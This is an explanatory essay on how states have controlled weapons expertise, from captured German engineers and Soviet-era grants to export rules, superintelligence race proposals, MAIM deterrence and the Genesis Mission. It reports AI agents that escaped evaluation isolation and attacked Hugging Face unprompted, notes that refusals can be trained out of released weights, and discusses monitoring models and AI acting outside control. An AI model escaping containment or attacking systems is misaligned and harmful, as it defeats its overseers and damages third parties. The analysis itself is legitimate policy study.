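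The Soviet Union recruited German specialists by force. Early on 22 October 1946, in Operation Osoaviakhim, soldiers woke specialists in the Soviet zone and told them to pack for the train to Russia. The soldiers promised them a five-year contract, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. About 2,300 experts went that night, and some 3,000 in all between 1945 and 1947. Few had meant to leave Germany, and only a minority had a university degree.

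Aviation specialists were the largest group, making up 1,250 of the 2,200 people on the list that the operation's commander received beforehand, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. The armaments ministry was to get about 500 people and the communications ministry 350. Another 30 were to go to the Ministry of Agricultural Machine-Building, which was secretly developing rockets and a cruise missile, according to Aviation of World War II. Estimates of the number of rocket engineers vary. RussianSpaceWeb, using Russian records, gives 177, of whom 112 had an engineering degree or a higher qualification.

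### How much time the Germans saved

Historians generally credit the Germans with helping Soviet engineers master the V-2 quickly, but give them much less credit for later Soviet rockets. The Soviet copy, the R-1, flew in 1948. Sergei Korolev, who became the chief Soviet rocket designer, saw the Germans as competitors and opposed their involvement from the start, according to his colleague Boris Chertok. The Soviets kept the Germans out of their main design work and sent most of them home in the early 1950s. Korolev's bureau then built the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, without them.

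Von Braun's team had more influence because the Americans let it lead. Its Redstone missile became the basis for the rocket that launched the first American satellite in 1958. But the first American intercontinental missile, Atlas, came mainly from a US company, Convair. Nobody can say how many years the Germans saved either country, since both also had captured rockets and drawings, and capable engineers of their own.

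Jet engines are a similar case. The CIA's *German Engineers in the USSR*, a report from the early 1950s, describes how Germans at a Soviet plant had the BMW-003 engine ready for mass production by early 1947. It also repeats a Soviet claim that this type of engine powered the first jet fighters in Korea. The claim is doubtful because the MiG-15, the main Soviet fighter in that war, used a copy of the Rolls-Royce Nene, which Britain had agreed to sell to the Soviet Union in 1946. German designs powered earlier Soviet jets, so they probably helped the air force adopt jets sooner, but Britain's sale of a better engine did more for the aircraft that fought in Korea.

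### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

The collapse of the Soviet Union left between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists with shrinking pay or no work. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorists. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and a sister centre in Ukraine followed. Unlike Operation Paperclip, which had moved experts to America, the centres paid scientists to do peaceful research where they were, so the United States gave up most of the benefit of their labour.

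GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) explains how the money reached the scientists. They proposed projects through their institutes, and their own government had to approve each project and certify their weapons experience. US officials and outside scientists then reviewed the project's quality and risks. These reviewers preferred teams in which at least half the members were senior weapons scientists, and they rejected a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites because it could also have launched several warheads. The centre paid the scientists directly into personal bank accounts. Senior people got $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

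The Moscow centre supported 2,764 projects worth $868 million from 1994 to 2012, according to ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* (2012). Of this, $541 million went to 75,180 scientists as grants, about $7,200 each. The price was low because the scientists had few other ways to earn money, and it had little to do with the damage they could have done. Paying every senior weapons scientist full-time, at $22 a day for 250 days a year, would have cost between $165 million and $410 million a year. Congress appropriated $227 million for the two centres between 1994 and 2001.

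The programme paid for only part of most scientists' time. In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists worked on US-funded projects, three quarters of them for four and a half months or less. Auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme could not fund their staff.

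The centres also depended on the host's consent. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev decreed Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC, which later moved to Kazakhstan. Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* reprints the decree. In January 2026 the Trump administration ordered the United States to leave the Ukrainian centre, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*.

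### Whether the grants worked

An early review, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), judged that the ISTC had made a positive impact on international security. Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) provided better evidence, from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the survey, reported that Western grants significantly reduced that share, while Russian grants did not. That difference suggests that money was not the only factor, and that contact with Western colleagues may also have mattered.

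Scientists who said they would consider a job would not necessarily have taken it, and those who sought Western grants may have been less inclined to work for such states anyway. The survey also missed some of the people who mattered most because, according to the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. The ISTC programme paid for the research, according to the same summary.

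The evidence is stronger for the effect of grants on research itself. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) stud. a separate programme, in which the financier George Soros gave over 28,000 Soviet scientists emergency grants of $500 each, about a year's salary. Anyone with three recent publications qualified, so Ganguli could compare scientists who just met the rule with those who just missed it. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and kept more of them in science. In Ganguli's 2011 draft, the gain from 1994 to 1997 was 1.9 papers on a base of 1.7.

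The grant had less effect on emigration. The draft shows no significant effect overall, but among Moscow scientists who continued to publish, the grant cut emigration by 32 percentage points. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the best scientists seems to have made it easier for the team leaders to leave, probably because they stayed productive enough to attract foreign employers. The ISTC also paid for team projects, so its funding might have had the same effect. But the comparison may be limited, because Soros's grants went to basic researchers and Ganguli identified emigrants by the foreign addresses on their papers, which would miss anyone who joined a secret weapons programme. Small sums kept people in science, but nobody has shown how many the ISTC kept from going to Iran or North Korea.

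Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, according to *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli, 2014).

### How US law came to control expertise

A government can also forbid its own experts to help foreigners. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the US president control "defense services" as well as weapons. Under the State Department's arms-traffic regulations, a company needs permission to help a foreigner design, build, test, repair or use a listed military item, even if it supplies no equipment. The requirement also covers training and help given inside the United States.

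In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral led a review of the cause, and the findings reached China. US officials treated this as unlicensed help, since advice on a launcher's guidance system can also improve a missile. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002.

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, argued that for civilian technology with military uses, the government should worry less about products than about the know-how to design and make them. The Commerce Department already treated sending technical data abroad as an export. Sharing the data with a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export only if the person sharing it knew or intended that it would leave the country. In 1994 the department dropped this condition and created the deemed-export rule.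 An engineer who shows a controlled chip design to an Iranian colleague in California now needs the same licence as one who emails it to Tehran. The rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and published research. Congress wrote the principle into law in 2018, and in June 2026 the government used the rule against an AI model.

In October 2022, as part of wider chip controls, the Commerce Department began requiring US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence to support the production of advanced chips at plants in China. The rule applied wherever in the world they worked, even if every machine and document came from another country. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. A year later the department exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or close allies, so the restriction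 now falls mainly on Americans who work for Chinese firms.

These rules cost the government far less than hiring the experts would, but they bind only people within reach of American law. A Chinese engineer who has spent ten years at a US chip company can return to China and use what he remembers.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hiring an engineer also keeps rivals from employing him. The Soviet Union could not employ von Braun while he worked for the US Army. When a ministry rents an AI model, its rivals can still use the same model unless chips are short, so the ministry can deny it to them only by restricting access. AI models are also easier to steal than human expertise is to seize. The Soviet Union had to move 2,300 experts and their families by train, while someone who steals a model's weights only has to copy them, and the original owner still has the model.

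People also carry skill that nobody has written down. Ganguli studied Russian scientists who moved to the United States and found that citations to their Soviet-era papers rose after the move, compared with similar papers by scientists who stayed. The papers were already available, but having the author nearby made them more useful. A model's skill is in its weights and is copied with the file. It may still lack the kind of knowledge German machinists took to Russia, such as how a particular engine part tends to crack, because nobody recorded it in a form a model could learn from.

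Engineers can refuse to work or deliberately work badly, and even the Soviet Union had to promise contracts to the German engineers it deported. An AI model may also refuse requests if its developer has trained it to, but anyone who has the model's weights can usually remove the refusals with further training.

However, a developer that keeps its model's weights has more control over the model than any employer had over its scientists. The ISTC could not see what its scientists did outside their projects. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record every request, charge by the hour and cut off a customer within minutes. But the customer keeps whatever the model has already produced, just as Soviet engineers kept what they had learned from the Germans after the Germans went home.

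## Proposals for a state-led superintelligence programme and for deterrence

Captured German engineers gave their new employers a head start of uncertain size in rockets and jets, but some writers expect AI to give its owner a lead in every kind of weapon at once. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to defeat or coerce any rival without serious losses of its own. They mean AI more capable than anything available in late 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, and superintelligence would be vastly better than people at nearly all of it. If such a lead is possible, a government has a reason to seek it, and rival states have a reason to use force to prevent that.

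### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The best-known argument for seeking that lead is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He observed that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing a similar factor, so effective computing power was growing roughly tenfold a year. Models were also gaining tools and learning to work as agents. He concluded that by 2027 they could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

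The next step is for AI to do AI research. Aschenbrenner expected hundreds of millions of copies of an AI researcher to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, and superintelligence to follow soon after. But experiments also need chips, and a shortage of them could slow research even with plenty of AI researchers.

He then applied the same reasoning to weapons. If automated scientists made a century of military progress in under ten years, a two-year lead would equal more than twenty years at the old pace. His example of a twenty- or thirty-year lead was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

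The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War leaves out several factors. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's technology was so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, that a more skilful army would have avoided. The coalition's advantage also came from equipment already in service, with crews who had trained on it for years, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

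Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines, infiltrating tiny drones and mass-producing interceptors. He mentioned Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped about 99%. That rate would not be nearly enough against nuclear missiles. If each of 300 missiles independently had a 1% chance of getting through, three would arrive on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. To be 95% sure of stopping all 300, the defence would need about a 99.98% chance of stopping each one, and no government could test such a system against the real opponent before relying on it.

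Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence because he believed that a lead of months might decide a war. In his forecast, the leading laboratories more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, on terms like those of a defence contractor. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars. His main reasons for wanting this were that start-ups cannot protect their secrets from Chinese intelligence and that no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction.

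He also argued that a lead would make the technology safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it controlled its AI, which a two-month lead would not allow. His plan for preventing misuse also required the United States to win the competition first. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules that kept superintelligence away from terrorists and states such as North Korea.

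### How his forecasts have fared

Some of the dates in Aschenbrenner's forecasts have passed. In June 2024, the best models scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while experts with doctorates scored about 80%. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of nearly 88% for its o3 model.

He expected AI to bring big technology companies over $100 billion a year by about 2026. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but if they are right, the combined annualised revenue of these two companies alone is well over his figure.

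He forecast an automated AI researcher by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have something less capable, an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that a frightening demonstration, perhaps AI hacking critical systems by itself, would change attitudes in Washington. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An investigation by METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents attacked without being told to, as in Aschenbrenner's example, but Hugging Face is not a critical system like a power grid.

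The government project was expected between late 2026 and 2028. In early October 2026 the leading laboratories were still competing companies, and the private sector was providing much of the funding he had expected from Congress. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. The federal government had intervened mainly to restrict the companies' models, although President Trump had just named the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

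Aschenbrenner was therefore broadly right about capability and revenue. This says little about his military claims, which concern systems that nobody has built.

### RAND's five problems and the security of a project

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, listed five dangers that a government might plan for, including a decisive weapon. Mitre (2025) presented them to a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

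The first problem is "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back in kind. The second is a systemic shift in power, as states that adopt AI widely pull ahead in many areas. The third is that AI could teach nonexperts to build weapons of mass destruction, the fourth is that AI could act on its own outside human control, and the fifth is that the race itself could cause instability. Mitre warned that this instability could depend as much on governments' beliefs about a rival's AI as on its actual capabilities.

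NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, adds that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, a state that hurries to get a wonder weapon first gives its rivals more reason to panic, and one that restricts access to its models to stop amateurs from using them may also keep them from the engineers who would spread their use.

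Because nobody knows when or whether AGI will arrive, Mitre recommends that the government experiment with enough computing power to learn what advanced AI can do, and plan for several contingencies. RAND has begun to rehearse some of these, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an AI crisis. Such preparations are cheap and useful even if AGI is decades away, whereas a trillion-dollar project is a gamble on one scenario.

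In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the US consultancy Gladstone AI, considered how to protect a state-led superintelligence programme. They concluded that cheap attacks could put existing data centres out of action for months, that many components come from China, and that the AI laboratories could not keep out determined spies. They wanted new sites designed for security from the start, because it is hard to add later.

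A project would also need protection from its own AI. Aschenbrenner suggested using encrypted hardware, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and having other models monitor the ones doing the work. He thought the monitoring might take as much computing power as the work itself, in which case a secure data centre would get only half as much engineering from its chips as it would without monitoring.

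### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that states would have "a big incentive" to disable a rival's data centres before the rival's lead became permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on that incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

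The argument for deterrence starts with a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, it may be able to neutralise every other country's forces, including nuclear ones. The rival's promises of good behaviour give little assurance, because it could break them once nobody was able to resist. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including its allies. Both outcomes threaten the first state's survival, so it will try to stop the project while it still can.

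The project is also easy to damage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and it depends on a fragile supply chain. Since every great power can sabotage the others, each should expect its own bid for dominance to fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

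Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses to a rival's AI project. A state starts by spying on the project to learn what to target. It can then sabotage it covertly, using insiders to tamper with data or hackers to make a training run produce a poor model. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. If covert sabotage fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then attack the data centre itself with conventional weapons. The last step is to threaten assets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

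Deterrence can keep the peace only if several conditions hold. States must be able to see roughly how far a rival has got, or they will attack harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. Data centres must stay vulnerable to attack. There must be a recognisable threshold, and each side must know what the other will do when someone crosses it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people and is less likely to start a war.

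"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI. It says that a huge complex in the desert would be easy to see and to hit, and that the project's sponsors would have to assume China would do nothing as the United States approached permanent dominance.

### Objections and replies

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues question whether MAIM would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would still push a determined racer towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. If it carried on, everyone would know its intentions. Much of this reply is about slowing a race rather than preventing one. A stronger answer is that the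 two losses differ, since a state that stops short of superintelligence keeps its data centres and can go on using them for ordinary work.

The threshold is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja would set it at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation. David Abecassis objects that this research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds.

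But a rival may not be able to tell when a laboratory has crossed the line, because AI may go from helping researchers to replacing them without a clear date. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague lines. They note that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas automation inside a company can advance a little every week.

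Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that retaliation and attribution would be as reliable as they are with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the two misunderstand MAIM, which works by preemption, so sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who did it. They are right about the project, but attribution still matters for peace, because a government whose data centre fails during a crisis may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

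Rehman and his colleagues warn that faulty intelligence could lead to premature attacks, as does Jason Ross Arnold in separate work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that MAIM reduces it through talks, agreed escalation ladders and inspection. They also expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence, which would make a mistaken attack easier to order.

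MAIM also conflicts with Gladstone AI's advice to remove the weaknesses that MAIM relies on. A government could partly reconcile the two by guarding model weights closely against theft while leaving data centres exposed to attack by other states. This would help prevent misuse, because criminals and terrorists want the weights. However, it would be difficult to justify to the investors who paid for the data centres, and copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive an attack.

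### What would upset deterrence

Whether a weaker state attacks depends on how abruptly AI improves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with former officials and other experts, considers two nations, one of which is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker nation can tolerate its position and would lose more by attacking than by staying behind. If capability jumps abruptly, it may prefer attacking now to suffering a much worse loss later.

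A simple calculation shows the difference. Let L be what the weaker state would lose if the leader gained dominance, p the chance that this happens, q the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > C

If L is 5,000, C is 200 and q is one half, the state should attack once it puts p above 8%. If AI improves gradually and the weaker state would lose only 300 from the leader's advantage, no value of p would justify an attack.

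If gains are abrupt, a great deal depends on whether a government's estimate is 5% or 10%, and it may have little evidence for either figure. Pruet and colleagues point out that discoveries made inside a small data centre could be practically invisible from outside. Secret weapons programmes used to need test sites and thousands of staff, which gave other countries some warning. By contrast, a state that believes it will have time to respond to a rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first.

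Pruet and colleagues worry most about breakthroughs that would threaten nuclear forces. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines that an enemy cannot find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress at the old rate by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. One possible breakthrough is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed discovery.

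AI might also expose secrets without spying, by rediscovering them. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication between strangers, and kept it secret, but outside researchers discovered it independently a few years later. A capable model might work out weapons physics in the same way. Codebreaking is a particular risk, because a state that suspects that an enemy can read or fake its orders may act hastily in a crisis.

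AI progress could also fall between gradual and abrupt, with systems that are extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere. Of the three possibilities, this one best describes present systems, most clearly in computer security. MAIM assumes a contest over general superintelligence, but an AI that excelled only at finding submarines could be just as destabilising and might need a much smaller data centre.

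To make such risks easier to judge, Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how much AI output each nation can sustain and how quickly it could redirect that capacity in an emergency. A country with more chips may still be slower to redirect them if dozens of companies own them. As OpenAI staff, they have an interest in presenting their product as important to national power, but they acknowledge that none of the experts they interviewed claimed to be able to predict what will happen.

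### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reason for starting a superintelligence project is also a reason against it. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risk of war between nuclear powers, so the greater the advantage a government expects, the more dangerous it should consider the race. If superintelligence might escape control, racing raises that risk too.

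They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back, but only if the other does too. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, the state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Showing restraint, such as by letting foreign inspectors into data centres, can therefore change the rival's choice. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did, and showing restraint would achieve nothing.

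The disagreement is largely about whether that number should be 3 or 5. The number falls if the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack before it finishes. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that losing control is a danger, since OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions while far less capable than a superintelligence would be. Competition also gives a laboratory less time to find out why such escapes happen.

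Aschenbrenner accepts most of these dangers but still thinks an early treaty is unrealistic. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating, whereas a few months of secret work on superintelligence might be enough to win. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that voluntary halts would not last without a way to detect and stop violations. They suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centres and hardware that reports where chips are. Aschenbrenner's alternative is a deal that the United States offers once its victory is certain, but China would have the most reason to attack in the months before that offer.

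RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid changes that might follow it. A government's mistaken belief that its rival is close to a decisive advantage could be enough to start a war.

The belief may well be wrong. Mitre, like Ding, thinks adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues by comparing the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could even slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories.

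Computer attacks avoid most of the testing and production that delay other weapons, so they are the most plausible way for a lead of months in AI to matter. An attacker might disable a rival's logistics, satellites and communications faster than the rival could repair them. Disabling a nuclear deterrent is much harder. British missile submarines, for example, carry handwritten instructions from the prime minister in a safe, for use if the country has been destroyed, and a computer attack cannot change them.

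## Public investment: the Genesis Mission and the nuclear weapons laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use AI for science and engineering across the government. It is a looser effort than the single government project that Aschenbrenner forecast, which the United States has not set up. The Department of Energy runs the mission and owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers. Two of the laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design nuclear warheads, and a third, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts.

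### What the president ordered

In the White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers to commercial cloud computing, scientific data, simulation programs, AI agents and robotic laboratories. An agent might propose recipes for a new alloy, simulate them, and send the best one to a robot that makes and tests a sample.

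The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 120 days to choose the first data and models, and 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. He also had to write rules on who owns inventions, vet the platform's users and report results to the president every year. The order provided no money, and most of the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

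Officials later added the goal of doubling the productivity of American research and development, on which the country spends about $1 trillion a year. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, wants to do this within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026) reports that the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, had spoken of five years. Research productivity has no agreed measure, so it will be hard to tell whether the goal has been met on either timeline.

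### What it has delivered

The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. By July the list had grown to 33, including the design of weapons components with AI agents. On 22 July, a month before the deadline, the department showed the platform in a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The part most likely to be useful soon is a gateway that lets researchers pick a commercial model and start work without waiting for a purchase. A single login covers laboratories, universities and companies. If Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, the gateway may do more for the country than a breakthrough at one laboratory.

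By late November, teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for AI to use. Gil told FedScoop that a huge amount of this work remained and that many scientific instruments still needed upgrading (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

In July the department also awarded grants worth $250 million to 278 projects, chosen from about 5,000 proposals. One three-year nuclear energy project received $60 million of that, leaving an average of under $700,000 for each of the others. In October the department added 12 awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The October projects include a digital twin of a fusion device and AI that designs microchips for extreme cold and radiation. These are specialised systems, far short of the superintelligence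 that Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks write about, although the department now calls such tools "Super Intelligence".

### Frontier models in the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos runs models from OpenAI and other companies on a supercomputer called Venado, which has its own network for national security work, according to *Aires Tide Designed with AI, Supercomputers, and 3D Printing*. Researchers have used it to look for new materials, study frontier models, and do astrophysics.

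Venado has 2,560 combined processors, each about as fast as an H100. Under the assumptions used earlier for a data centre of 100,000 chips, it could run about 13,000 agents at once if it did nothing else. El Capitan, a $600 million machine at Livermore with 43,808 chips, could run about 220,000. In principle, then, the laboratories already own enough chips for the 100,000 agents that Generous and colleagues wondered about. But the government built El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, and running agents would take time away from that work.

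Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the national security community had little ability to use the most powerful models on its most important problems. They blamed slow procurement and a lack of suitable computers. They also thought China had connected its AI companies to its armed forces much more closely than the United States had. They want the laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing for agents to search continuously for military breakthroughs. Because they expect resistance from within the existing structure, they also want a separate organisation inside the laboratories to try new ways of working.

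The clearest engineering result so far is Aires Tide, an 11-foot, 3D-printed test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience in flight. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, unveiled it in June 2026 as its first breakthrough under Genesis. The NNSA claims the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce than a conventional one. Aerospace Testing International reports that the work took five months instead of around two years, which is closer to five times faster.

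In May, engineers dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over a US Army range in Utah, according to 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle*. A photograph in D2P Magazine shows them preparing a half-size model for release from a balloon. Such a drop can test the vehicle's stability and instruments, but it is a weak test of heat resistance. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while a long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000 metres a second.

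It is also unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI. By the formula used earlier for weapons programmes, even instantaneous engineering would cut two years to five months only if engineering had taken 79% of that time. 3D printing probably shortened the manufacturing as well. The laboratories built Aires Tide as a demonstrator, not for production, so they could skip much of the testing that a weapon needs before it enters service. "AI-designed" can mean anything from a language model writing simulation code to older software that adjusts a shape until it performs better.

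AI could save more time in simulation, on which the laboratories have relied since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Generous and colleagues point to FourCastNet, an AI weather model reported to run 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, faster hardware alone would not have achieved this speedup until about 2045. A fast model of a nuclear explosion would be harder to check than a weather model, whose predictions can be compared with the next day's weather. Weapons designers could check it only against old test data, smaller experiments and their slower simulations. They could safely use it to discard bad designs, but would probably still run the slow simulation on any design they meant to build.

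### Public and private sums

Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft in November capped spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. A stopgap law kept the department's spending at the previous year's level until 11 December, FedScoop reports.

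Officials also quote a larger figure of more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, which the administration announced in July. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, announced over $400 million for 20 test beds. The Pentagon planned to provide over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of the total therefore depended on budgets that Congress had not yet passed. Some may also come at the expense of other science, though Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

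The table compares these sums with the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The last column shows how long the four companies would take to spend each sum. The agencies' total includes the Pentagon's money.

| Sum | Billions of dollars | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for Genesis, fiscal 2027 | 0.47 | 6 hours |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | 1.2 | 14 hours |
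| Pentagon's planned share of Genesis, fiscal 2027 | over 1.3 | 16 hours |
| Industry's contributions to Genesis | 2.5 | 30 hours |
| Federal agencies' commitments to Genesis | over 5 | 60 hours |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | 725 | 1 year |

The comparison is unfair to the government in some ways, but correcting for them would not close a gap of more than a hundredfold. The companies' money also pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, while Genesis can use laboratories and data that taxpayers have funded for decades. The Pentagon also buys AI outside Genesis.

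### Owning, buying, subsidising and regulating

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The government owned the factories and the product because nobody else was making atomic bombs. A government that wanted to own frontier AI in the same way would have to outspend the companies already building it or take them over.

Owning the computer but not the model, as with Venado, is much cheaper and suits research that cannot leave a classified network. The main drawback is that the hardware becomes outdated quickly. Venado fell from 11th to 26th in the ranking of the world's fastest computers within a few years of its launch.

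Buying access is even cheaper because companies spread a model's development cost over customers worldwide. The government gets the newest models, but it has to accept the supplier's terms or negotiate better ones, which has caused trouble in the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies.

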